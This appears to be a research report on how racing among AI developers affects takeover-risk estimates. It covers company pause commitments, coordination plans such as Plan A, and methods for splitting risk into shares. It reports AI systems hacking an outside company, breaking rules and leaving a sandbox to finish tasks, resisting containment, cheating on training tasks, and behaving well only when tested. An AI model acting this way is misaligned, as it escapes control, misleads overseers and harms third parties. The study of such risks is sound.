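Carlsmith and the builders of race models worry most about the last case, which may well be the usual one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first row will seldom apply. Anthropic adds that it may still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give that statement when the next company is three months behind.

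"Highly capable" also leaves room for judgement. It roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps to double the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. A developer in a close race has a motive to interpret such uncertain cases in its own favour.

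Other companies have similar provisions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

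These clauses support the assumption that caution weakens when rivals don't share it. They are also more open than a private decision to cut corners, and a company that publishes its conditions makes it easier for others to meet them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm may hold back if the other does too, and a firm in that position would announce this with a conditional promise.

### Models that companies held back

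Developers have also given up sales and time. Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the general public. According to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, no company had done this with a new model since OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. The reason was the risk of misuse, since the model could find unknown security flaws in almost all important software, and a public release would have let anyone with a credit card exploit them. So a company will withhold its best product when the danger is concrete and close, but this decision didn't depend on whether the model was aligned.

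OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 bear more directly on misalignment. In July, an AI agent that OpenAI was still testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which surprised OpenAI's own officials. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). It also delayed a model's release for a safety review. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of misalignment incidents. These incidents look like the warning shots that Carlsmith hoped people would heed, and the companies did so to some extent.

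In November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the race is as close as he says, the delay may have erased a good part of any lead Anthropic had.

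Under another, less demanding measure, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. In the earlier example of a model that makes research 50% faster, the company would lose about one week's worth of research during the wait. Lotz reports that Amodei presents the measure as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit.

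In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he repeats that this race is very real, but argues that good practice also spreads, because recruits and customers reward it and other companies then copy it. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His view of the race is therefore compatible with a six-week delay, but not with an indefinite one unless he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

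A few days before that essay, the news site Axios published a much less reassuring account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

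Staff were also debating whether to restrict future models to internal use, which would leave most of the takeover risk in place. In its August risk report, Anthropic treats internal use as more likely to lead to catastrophe than customer use. A company that stops selling a model but still uses it to write code and run experiments loses revenue while keeping much of its advantage over rivals.

Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety, which a company without rivals could also do. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills's many sources were anonymous, and readers can't check the tests they described, but their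 account fits the delays both companies announced.

### From small flaws to large ones

A company that releases a model with a small known fault hasn't revealed much about how it would treat a catastrophic one. Suppose half of all developers would never release a system they suspected of seeking power, and the other half would release one under pressure. If 95% of the first group and all of the second release models with minor faults, seeing a company release such a model raises the chance that it belongs to the second group from 50% to only 51%.

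Carlsmith's model of the decision explains why both groups would behave alike. In the earlier example based on it, waiting was worth 80 to a developer without a rival and 20 to one with a rival close behind. If a chatbot that is certain to flatter people brings in 90 and its developer loses 5 through complaints and embarrassment, deploying it is worth 85. That is more than waiting is worth to either developer, so even the one without a rival deploys it.

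With the dangerous system from the same example, the developer gains 100 if the system is aligned, but gains 60 and loses 500 if it isn't. If the developer is certain that the system is misaligned, deploying it is worth −440, and the developer holds it back even in a race. If the developer puts the chance of misalignment at p, deployment is worth 100 − 540 × p. The developer then deploys if p is below about 4% without a rival, or below about 15% with one close behind. Rivalry therefore makes a large difference in this example only when the developer suspects misalignment but isn't certain of it.

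Forecasters would therefore learn most from how companies act on a modest suspicion of something terrible. Few of the decisions described here come close to that. OpenAI overrode a vague suspicion about GPT-4o, but the stakes were lower. Anthropic delayed training as a precaution when the stakes were higher, without any incident forcing it to, which counts in its favour. If Mills's sources are right, the companies now face such a choice with their unreleased models, and have so far kept them from the public but not necessarily from their own staff.

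There is some reason to give the small flaws a little more weight. Anthropic found it reassuring that Mythos 5.1 broke rules to complete a user's task and not for a goal of its own. But Carlsmith argues that AI systems seek power because it helps with almost any objective, and a model that leaves its sandbox to finish a job has taken unauthorized access for the same reason. Such a model still lacks an objective that outlasts the job and the ability to keep the access it has taken.

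Low rates of misaligned behavior may also be less reassuring than they seem. In the discussion *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani puts the existential risk from misalignment above 10% even if every AI system behaves roughly as intended in the vast majority of cases, because of what might happen in the rest. On this view, a fault in one output in 10,000 could matter a great deal, since ten million outputs would contain a thousand such faults. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that systems with consistently bad goals account for most of the risk, though he thinks rare lapses make it considerably more likely that the world ends up with such systems. On his view, the fault matters mainly as a sign of what later systems might be like.

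Developers may also become unable to tell a small flaw from a large one. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models are now so aware of their situation that tests reveal little about how they would behave if they thought nobody was watching, and that they will increasingly seem aligned even when they aren't. Cotra raises the related possibility that training has only taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. If they are right, the most dangerous system released would probably be one that had passed every test and that its developer believed was safe. The companies' record with known faults would then be a poor guide to the risk, and competition would matter mainly because it leaves developers less time to find unknown faults.

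## How much lower are the estimates when rivals are assumed to coordinate?

Most takeover estimates average over every way that companies and governments might behave. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, have also estimated the risk under particular kinds of behaviour. Both expect it to be far lower if rivals cooperate for about ten years than if they race. These are unusually direct judgements about how much competition adds to the risk, although the futures they compare differ in other ways too.

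### Five levels of effort

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent a takeover, and therefore by how long developers can spend on safety.

| Plan | Who makes an effort | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperate internationally and keep AI progress slow | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years |
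| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a largely uninterested company, with limited computing power | Less than under Plan C |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Even the 7% is higher than Carlsmith's original 5%. But Carlsmith's figure includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070, whereas Greenblatt assumes in every plan that very powerful AI is coming.

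Rivalry accounts for only part of the 68-percentage-point difference between Plan A and Plan E. People may make no effort because they fear falling behind or because they don't believe in the danger. Even a company with no competitors could follow Plan E if its managers didn't think takeover was a real risk, and a truce between companies wouldn't change the minds of managers who think this way.

A cleaner comparison would keep the developer's goodwill the same and change only its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* allows a rough version of this. It summarises a draft by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, on what a responsible company should do under Plan C. In that scenario, the company is ahead of everyone else and its leaders are willing to slow down for several months to avoid a takeover, but a competitor will overtake it within 1 to 12 months.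 Greenblatt and Larsen write that even if the company follows their advice, takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome".

Greenblatt's estimate is 7% with ten years and international cooperation. People in both futures take the danger seriously, so much of the difference must come from the time lost to competition. The comparison is still loose, because "most likely" needn't mean more than 50% when there are several possible outcomes, and Greenblatt and Larsen describe their draft as very rough. They also assume that the company's leaders are inclined to press on and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning. They discuss an alternative in which the company stops, lets its competitors overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it could share, but they doubt that any chief executive would agree to this.

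### A deal between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes international cooperation in much more detail. The project calls this year-by-year scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement, also called Plan A, that delays superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, including Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland, so Greenblatt's estimates and Kokotajlo's are not independent.

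Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement would work. The two countries first locate the world's AI chips. The project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of these and move them to data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. The countries then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as top human experts and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. They go on to superintelligence only when they are very confident that alignment is solved.

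Companies also have to publish how they train their models. This would weaken the motive to race, because a company gains much less from finding a better algorithm if it has to share it. *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) quotes a passage from the scenario that calls the race "a central upstream factor" in high takeover risk.

In July, Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. He puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% if governments carry out Plan A. The authors' estimates of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A, or something like it, range from 5% to 20%.

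That last range depends on politics and can change quickly. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan by early August. He said he was encouraged that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

### One number made from two futures

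To give a single estimate, a forecaster has to average over futures with and without an agreement between rivals, as in the earlier example of a developer that may or may not be in a race.

Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" isn't an exact number, so suppose that the risk without an agreement is 55%. With a 10% chance of agreement and a 15% risk under it, the total is

0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.51

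If the agreement were certain, the total would fall from 51% to 15%, a reduction of about seven tenths. This result depends a good deal on the 55% figure, which is invented.

| Risk without an agreement | Total, with a 10% chance of agreement | Share of the total that a certain agreement would remove |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 47% |
| 55% | 51% | 71% |
| 75% | 69% | 78% |

Within the authors' range, the chance of an agreement has little effect on the total. With the 55% restored, a 5% chance gives a total of 53%, and a 20% chance gives 47%. But a forecaster who accepted the same 15% and 55% and considered an agreement 90% likely would get only 19%. The forecasters behind the 51% and the 19% disagree only about how likely governments are to reach an agreement, but someone who saw just those totals might think they disagreed about AI.

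Kokotajlo's pessimism is partly of this kind. When 80,000 Hours asked whether people would solve alignment with enough time, he said they probably would if they carried out Plan A really well, but that, all things considered, he doesn't expect them to solve it in time.

### What else separates the two futures

All of these figures are personal judgements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Kokotajlo said of the 15% that different people would give different answers.

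His two figures also cover different outcomes. Loss of control is close to what this report calls takeover. "Total catastrophe" is broader, since the plan is also meant to prevent a world war and a seizure of power by a few people who control obedient AI. If a third of the 15% came from those other causes, the risk of takeover under the agreement would be 10%. Comparing "more likely than not" with 15% therefore probably understates how much Kokotajlo expects the agreement to reduce takeover risk.

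Futures in which rivals coordinate may also be safer for reasons other than the coordination. Suppose that 20% of possible futures have competent governments. In those, the risk of takeover is 15% and governments reach an agreement 40% of the time. In the other 80%, the risk is 55% and governments agree 2.5% of the time. Suppose also that the agreement has no effect on the risk. Governments then reach an agreement in 10% of futures overall, and the risk is 23% in those futures and about 50% in the rest. The agreement appears to more than halve the risk, but the whole difference arises because competent governments both lower the risk and are more likely to reach an agreement.

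The bias could also make an agreement look less useful than it is. If governments agree only after a frightening accident, they may do so mostly in futures where alignment is hardest. Kokotajlo recommends Plan A, so he presumably means that adopting it would cause most of the improvement, but a reader can't tell how much he allowed for the competence of governments that would adopt it.

Besides an end to racing, Plan A also requires open research, inspections, close monitoring of AI systems, and regulators who can recognise a dangerous one. Two companies that only agreed to slow down would get some extra time but none of these protections.

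Kokotajlo's team has some evidence from about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI can automate AI research. Players usually race, and by the end the AI systems could easily take over if they were misaligned. In one game, the people playing the AI systems warned that the systems couldn't safely align their successors and recommended a pause, but the people playing the companies refused because a rival might win.

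About ten exercises began with the United States and China already interested in a deal, and these went much better on average. They are useful evidence about how people behave under pressure, but almost no evidence about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned. They also show several ways coordination can fail. In roughly two games, governments limited computing power without opening up research, so alignment work made little progress. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, developers solved alignment, but the US president used the AI to become a dictator, which would be a catastrophe but not a takeover by misaligned AI.

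### If the agreement breaks down

The 15% presumably includes the possibility that governments adopt Plan A and later abandon it. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the team put the chance that the deal dissolves or weakens significantly by 2040 at about 50%. It also gave a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected by then.

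If half of all agreements fail and the overall risk of catastrophe is 15%, catastrophe can follow at most 30% of the failures, even if the agreements that hold never end badly. That is well below the "more likely than not" estimate for a world with no agreement. Anyone who accepts the 50% and 15% figures must therefore believe that a failed agreement still leaves the world much safer than no agreement at all.

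Kokotajlo believes this because researchers would have had extra years to study alignment, and because the agreement includes a way to destroy the computing power countries had added since it began, so a new race wouldn't start from a higher level. Some agreements might also weaken only after most of the work was done.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson is more worried. *Plan A, by AI-2040* quotes him arguing that if the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. The reviewer replies that the danger may depend more on how much people know about alignment when the race resumes, and that this knowledge should grow while the deal lasts. If Davidson is right, the estimate under coordination could be much too low. For example, if half of agreements failed, and catastrophe followed 55% of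 those and 5% of the others, the overall risk would be 30%, twice Kokotajlo's figure.

### What developers would do with the time

The case for coordination depends on more time making AI safer, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons why it would. Some are about deployment, and others are about why a system becomes misaligned.

Companies train models on large numbers of programming tasks, some of which are impossible to solve honestly. A model that cheats on such a task gets rewarded. Companies look for these tasks and remove or repair them, but Kokotajlo thinks they don't make this their highest priority because they are racing one another. If he is right, competition already causes some of today's misalignment, even though an engineer who examined the model would find only a technical fault.

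Another reason is that safer designs may be less efficient. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which people and other AI systems can check for signs of a plot. A model that reasoned in its own internal code might be five times as efficient but far harder to monitor. A developer with ten years could use the less efficient design, but one with a three-month lead would probably fall behind if it did.

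The resources that safety requires also affect how much the leader can help everyone else. Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors to adopt an alignment solution the leader shares if it takes few resources, but to refuse one that takes many if they are racing hard.

Like Carlsmith, Kokotajlo worries that a misaligned system might hide its faults. Developers may have to stop and start again with a different design several times on the way to superintelligence, and these delays would add up. He considers three months absurdly short. Even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, which is why Plan A relies on AI systems that are trustworthy enough to do most of the research.

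### Would careful builders fail too?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect even careful builders to fail with methods like today's, and they doubt that developers would ever have such trustworthy researchers.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the gap between what training rewards and what a system comes to want. For example, evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, and humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect a superintelligence's wants to be at least as far from what its makers intended, and expect it to have little use for people.

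Developers normally correct such mistakes by trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work here, because developers can't learn how a much stronger system will behave from tests on one too weak to take over, and nobody would survive a failed first attempt with the stronger one. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They consider the field closer to alchemy than to a mature science, and they propose a worldwide halt.

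On this view, agreeing to build superintelligence slowly and carefully over ten years would save few lives, whereas agreeing not to build it would save everyone. Competition still matters a great deal, but mainly because it keeps people from halting development, and less because it affects whether a developer that goes ahead will succeed. This is bleaker than Soares's position in his 2021 review of Carlsmith, where he put more weight on the short deadline.

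Their disagreement with Kokotajlo is narrower than it looks from the numbers. He told 80,000 Hours that, as he understands it, people at Soares's institute expect someone to approve an AI design that only seems aligned, before there are any trustworthy AI researchers to help. Kokotajlo thinks this is also the most likely way for Plan A to fail, especially in its first years. The two sides disagree mainly about how often regulators with time and full access to the research would make that mistake. It would be an honest mistake, and it could happen without any competitor being involved.

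### Could careless builders succeed?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued nearly the opposite in his 2023 essay *Success without dignity*. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the field of AI safety barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries. The title refers to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people who expect to lose should at least try to "die with dignity".

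Karnofsky reasons that the first AI systems to matter may be roughly as capable as humans, not vastly more so. Fairly basic precautions might be enough to control them, including more accurate feedback during training, tests for bad behaviour and using some AI systems to monitor others. Developers could then use large numbers of these systems to make the next generation safe. He doesn't claim this is sure to work, and he thinks extra effort is especially valuable because the outcome could go either way.

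If he is right, racing is dangerous but not necessarily fatal. Greenblatt's figures already allow for this, since a 75% risk under Plan E leaves a one-in-four chance of avoiding takeover even with almost no effort to prevent it. The more likely basic precautions are to work, the less likely a treaty is to make the difference between takeover and survival.

### When extra time makes a difference

A simplified model shows how the effect of coordination on the estimates depends on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose there are only three possibilities: present methods work even in a rush, they work only with ten years of careful work, or they fail even then. A race ends in takeover in the second and third cases, and coordination prevents takeover only in the second. Greenblatt's estimates of 75% for a race and 7% with coordination then imply probabilities of 25%, 68% and 7% for the three cases.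 The other two rows of this table use invented numbers.

| Forecaster | Works in a rush | Needs ten careful years | Fails even then | Risk in a race | Risk with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, if Plan E is treated as a race | 25% | 68% | 7% | 75% | 7% |
| A pessimist | 1% | 4% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| An optimist | 80% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

Ten careful years lower the risk estimate by only four percentage points for the pessimist, whose view resembles that of Yudkowsky and Soares. They lower it by 15 points for the optimist, who is more confident than Karnofsky claims to be, which is three quarters of a much smaller initial risk. Coordination matters most for Greenblatt because he thinks alignment is probably both hard and solvable. *Plan A, by AI-2040* expects at least half of its criticism to come from people who think alignment is much harder or much easier than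 it assumes. In this model, both groups would expect less benefit from the plan.

Ten years is a guess about how much time alignment needs and how long rivals can cooperate. If alignment took forty years, a ten-year agreement would be too short, just as a three-month lead would be. Plan A allows the pause to continue until the problem is solved, but Alexander gives several reasons why waiting becomes more dangerous. International agreements tend to collapse, and he notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project could slowly catch up. Better chips and algorithms would let more people train a dangerous system with less equipment. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that safe AI might have reduced.

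Mowshowitz accepts a critic's point that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to require it but easy enough to solve before the agreement breaks down. A forecaster's estimate that assumes coordination therefore still includes a guess about how long rivals can keep from racing.

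## Can one number be split into a technical share and a structural share?

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues against dividing a risk into structural and technical shares. Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, so they see no sense in asking what proportion is structural. They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. On this view, if an agreement between rivals would cut a takeover estimate by seven tenths, it would not follow that seven tenths of the risk is structural and the rest technical.

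They allow in a footnote that someone could define structural risks as those where structural causes are especially important, but say the category would have vague boundaries. Clarke wrote in a later comment on the post that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is "pretty unclear what 'mostly' means" when someone calls a risk mostly one of these.

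This may look like a quibble about words, but a small calculation supports it.

### Two causes and four futures

Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of being hard and a 50% chance of being easy. Developers have an 80% chance of racing and a 20% chance of coordinating, whether alignment is hard or easy. An imaginary forecaster gives these chances of takeover:

| | Developers race | Developers coordinate |
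|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 10% |
| Alignment is easy | 5% | 1% |

To get the overall risk, the forecaster weights each figure by how likely that future is:

0.4 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 19.1%

If developers were certain to coordinate and nothing else changed, the risk would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, a fall of 13.6 percentage points, or 71%. If alignment were certain to be easy and developers were as likely to race as before, the risk would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%, a fall of 14.9 points, or 78%.

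A reader might call the risk 71% structural after seeing only the effect of coordination, or 78% technical after seeing only the effect of easy alignment. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two shares add up to 149%.

Counting individual takeovers explains the excess. Out of 1,000 futures, 400 combine hard alignment with a race, and 160 of those end in takeover. Had the developers coordinated, there would have been 40, so coordination prevents 120. Had alignment been easy, there would have been 20, so easy alignment prevents 140. But even with both improvements there would have been 4 takeovers, which means that only 156 were preventable. Since 120 and 140 make 260, at least 104 takeovers must appear in both counts. (This assumes that neither improvement ever causes a takeover.)

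Each of those 104 cases required both a hard alignment problem and a race between developers. Making alignment easy would have prevented takeover in all of them, and so would ending the race, so the full 104 can be attributed to either cause.

### Cancers with two causes

Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. Their term "attributable fraction" means the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a given cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005) illustrate it in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* with invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year.

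| | Don't drink | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smoke | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, removing smoking would lower the rate from 12 to 3, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. Removing alcohol would lower it from 12 to 4, so 67% are attributable to drinking. The fractions add up to more than 100% because some cases need both causes. Rothman and Greenland point out that with enough causes, the sum has no upper limit.

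Shares attributed to separate causes can add up to more than 100% in real data too. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites worldwide estimates that attribute 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to eating too little fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These five shares alone add up to 115.8%.

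Causes can act years apart and still jointly produce an outcome. In *On causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2023) describe someone who smokes from age 18 to 20, works with asbestos from 45 to 65, and develops a lung cancer that would not have occurred without both. A race between AI developers could likewise contribute to a takeover years before it happens, for example by leading a company to choose a design that is efficient but hard to monitor. By the time the system misbehaved, the race might be over and the fault might look purely technical.

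People still try to make causes add up to 100%. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) gives the example of a 1981 table in which the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated the share of American cancer deaths due to each cause. Their best estimates came to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that the categories overlapped and hoped that nobody would add them together, but people did. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he listed the total as "200 or more".

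Krieger thinks people keep making this error because they are used to setting nature against nurture, as though each trait had to belong to one or the other. People can easily make the same mistake with the labels "technical" and "structural".

### What to do with the overlap

A forecaster who wants shares that add up to 100% has to decide how to count takeovers that need both technical and structural causes. Lee and Wu put these in a separate category. Their method divides the invented risk of 19.1% as follows.

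| What the takeover needs | Percentage points | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A race, but not hard alignment | 3.2 | 17% |
| Hard alignment, but not a race | 4.5 | 24% |
| Both | 10.4 | 54% |
| Neither | 1.0 | 5% |

Racing adds 3.2 percentage points when alignment is easy (0.8 × (5% − 1%)). Hard alignment adds 4.5 points when developers coordinate (0.5 × (10% − 1%)). More than half of the risk comes from the two causes in combination.

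This division shows the overlap, but it is easy to mistake the share due to one cause alone for the share that removing that cause would prevent. In Lee and Wu's data on Taiwanese men, chewing betel quid alone accounts for 18.5% of deaths from oral cancer, and another 27.1% require both betel quid and smoking. Ending betel quid chewing would therefore prevent 45.6% of the deaths. Similarly, coordination would remove 13.6 points of takeover risk, although only 3.2 are due to racing alone.

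Even this division rests on an assumption about individual cases that group averages can't confirm. Pearce and Greenland illustrate this with two people and two exposures. In the first case, one person falls ill after either exposure, and the other only after both. In the second case, each person is vulnerable to a different exposure. In both cases, half the group falls ill after either exposure alone and everyone does after both, but only in the first case does anyone need both exposures to fall ill. Similarly, a forecaster who knew the exact risk in all four futures still wouldn't know exactly how many takeovers needed both a hard problem and a race, so the 104 in the earlier count is a minimum.

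### The Shapley division

Another solution, from game theory, is Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a group's earnings among its members when what each member adds depends on who has already joined. For takeover, the members are the two causes, and the earnings are the risk that would disappear if both were removed.

The calculation removes the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results.

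| Order of removal | Removed by coordination | Removed by easy alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, then easy alignment | 19.1 − 5.5 = 13.6 | 5.5 − 1.0 = 4.5 |
| Easy alignment, then coordination | 4.2 − 1.0 = 3.2 | 19.1 − 4.2 = 14.9 |
| Average | 8.4 | 9.7 |

Once alignment is easy, only 4.2 points of risk are left, and coordination takes that down to 1.

The Shapley division therefore makes 8.4 points structural and 9.7 technical, or 44% and 51% of the risk. The remaining point is assigned to neither because takeover is still possible when alignment is easy and developers coordinate. With only two causes, the method splits the 10.4 points of overlap equally between them.

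Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, use the same kind of average to study stroke. They consider ten risk factors, which can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so they average over a random sample of those orders.

The shares now add up properly, but splitting the overlap evenly is a choice. *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications* defends a game-theoretic division as the only one that satisfies three reasonable principles, but that argument works only for people who accept all three. Someone who preferred to divide the overlap in proportion to what each cause does alone would get 7.5 structural points and 10.6 technical points, with no change in anyone's beliefs about AI.

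The split also depends on how many causes the forecaster lists. Suppose a race requires both rivalry between developers and the absence of binding rules, so removing either would end it. If the forecaster lists these as two separate causes, the Shapley method divides the overlap three ways. The technical share falls from 9.7 points to 8.0 and the two structural causes together get 10.1, so describing the race in more detail makes the structural share the larger one.

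Some problems need a convention, such as the Shapley value, for dividing a total among its causes. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* applies it to lawsuits in which several people caused one loss and a court has to divide the damages among them. But *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, which uses Shapley values to compare barriers to reform, presents them as an allocation under a chosen formula, "not as a causal claim".

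Nobody has to split takeover risk into technical and structural shares. A government choosing between a treaty and alignment research needs to know what each would achieve, what it would cost, and what is already in place. In the invented example, making alignment easy lowers the risk by 14.9 points if developers may race and by 4.5 if they are certain to coordinate. The average, 9.7, is too low for the first case and too high for the second.

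### When one cause does dominate

Changing one number in the original table is enough to make the risk mostly technical or mostly structural, and the division is then much less arbitrary.

| Change to the original table | Total risk | Removed by coordination | Removed by easy alignment | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 13.6 points | 14.9 points | 1 point |
| Hard alignment with coordination: 36% instead of 10% | 21.7% | 3.2 points | 17.5 points | 1 point |
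| Easy alignment with a race: 31% instead of 5% | 29.5% | 24.0 points | 4.5 points | 1 point |

If we use the 36% figure, careful developers who face a hard problem fail nearly as often as reckless ones, which is a milder version of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In this case, coordination would remove 15% of the risk and easy alignment would remove 81%, so it is fair to call the risk "mostly technical".

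In the 31% estimate, a workable method of alignment exists, but developers in a race often don't take the time to use it. Coordination removes 81% of the risk, while easy alignment removes only 15%, so the risk is mostly structural.

In both cases, the points removed plus the one left over add up exactly to the total, so there is no overlap to divide and it doesn't matter which cause is removed first. Clarke and Whittlestone's objection is therefore a little too strong as a general rule. Asking for a share makes sense when the effects of the causes add together, but a forecaster has to establish that they do, and in the original table they don't.

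A share of this kind can also change with circumstances, even if alignment stays just as hard. If the chance of a race in the original table fell from 80% to 20%, the total risk would be 8.9%, and guaranteed coordination would remove 38% of it instead of 71%.

### A cause that everyone takes for granted

Disagreements between forecasters are a poor guide to the technical and structural shares, because people can attribute an outcome only to the cause that varies among the cases they see. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that chickens develop only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet.

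Krieger quotes a similar remark by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

Forecasters who all assume a race are like the farmer with only yellow corn. In the original table, a forecaster who is sure that alignment is hard gives an estimate of 40%, and one who is sure it is easy gives 5%. Coordination would lower the higher estimate to 10%, but because the two forecasters disagree only about alignment, an observer could easily conclude that the risk is a technical matter.

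### Why Carlsmith's premises don't fill the table

Carlsmith's six premises don't supply the numbers for a table like this, mainly because they follow a single path to catastrophe. This is true even though the difficulty premise seems to match the technical part, and the damage premise, where he is pessimistic about coordination, seems to match the structural part.

Every premise along that path is necessary, because the product is zero if any one of them is false. Each premise therefore has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the six fractions add up to 600%. The Shapley method would give each premise one sixth of the risk, whether its probability was 40% or 95%, so we would learn nothing about AI from the result.

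We need the risk in futures that leave the path for the table, but Carlsmith says very little about it. He describes his result as a lower bound because the six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, and he would add only a percentage point or two for all of them together. Futures where APS systems are feasible and strongly wanted but alignment isn't much harder than misalignment have a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 31%. If all of the added risk fell in those futures, the risk within them would be roughly 3% to 6%. But some of his examples fall outside them, such as a system that someone builds out of curiosity when incentives are weak, so the true figure should be lower.

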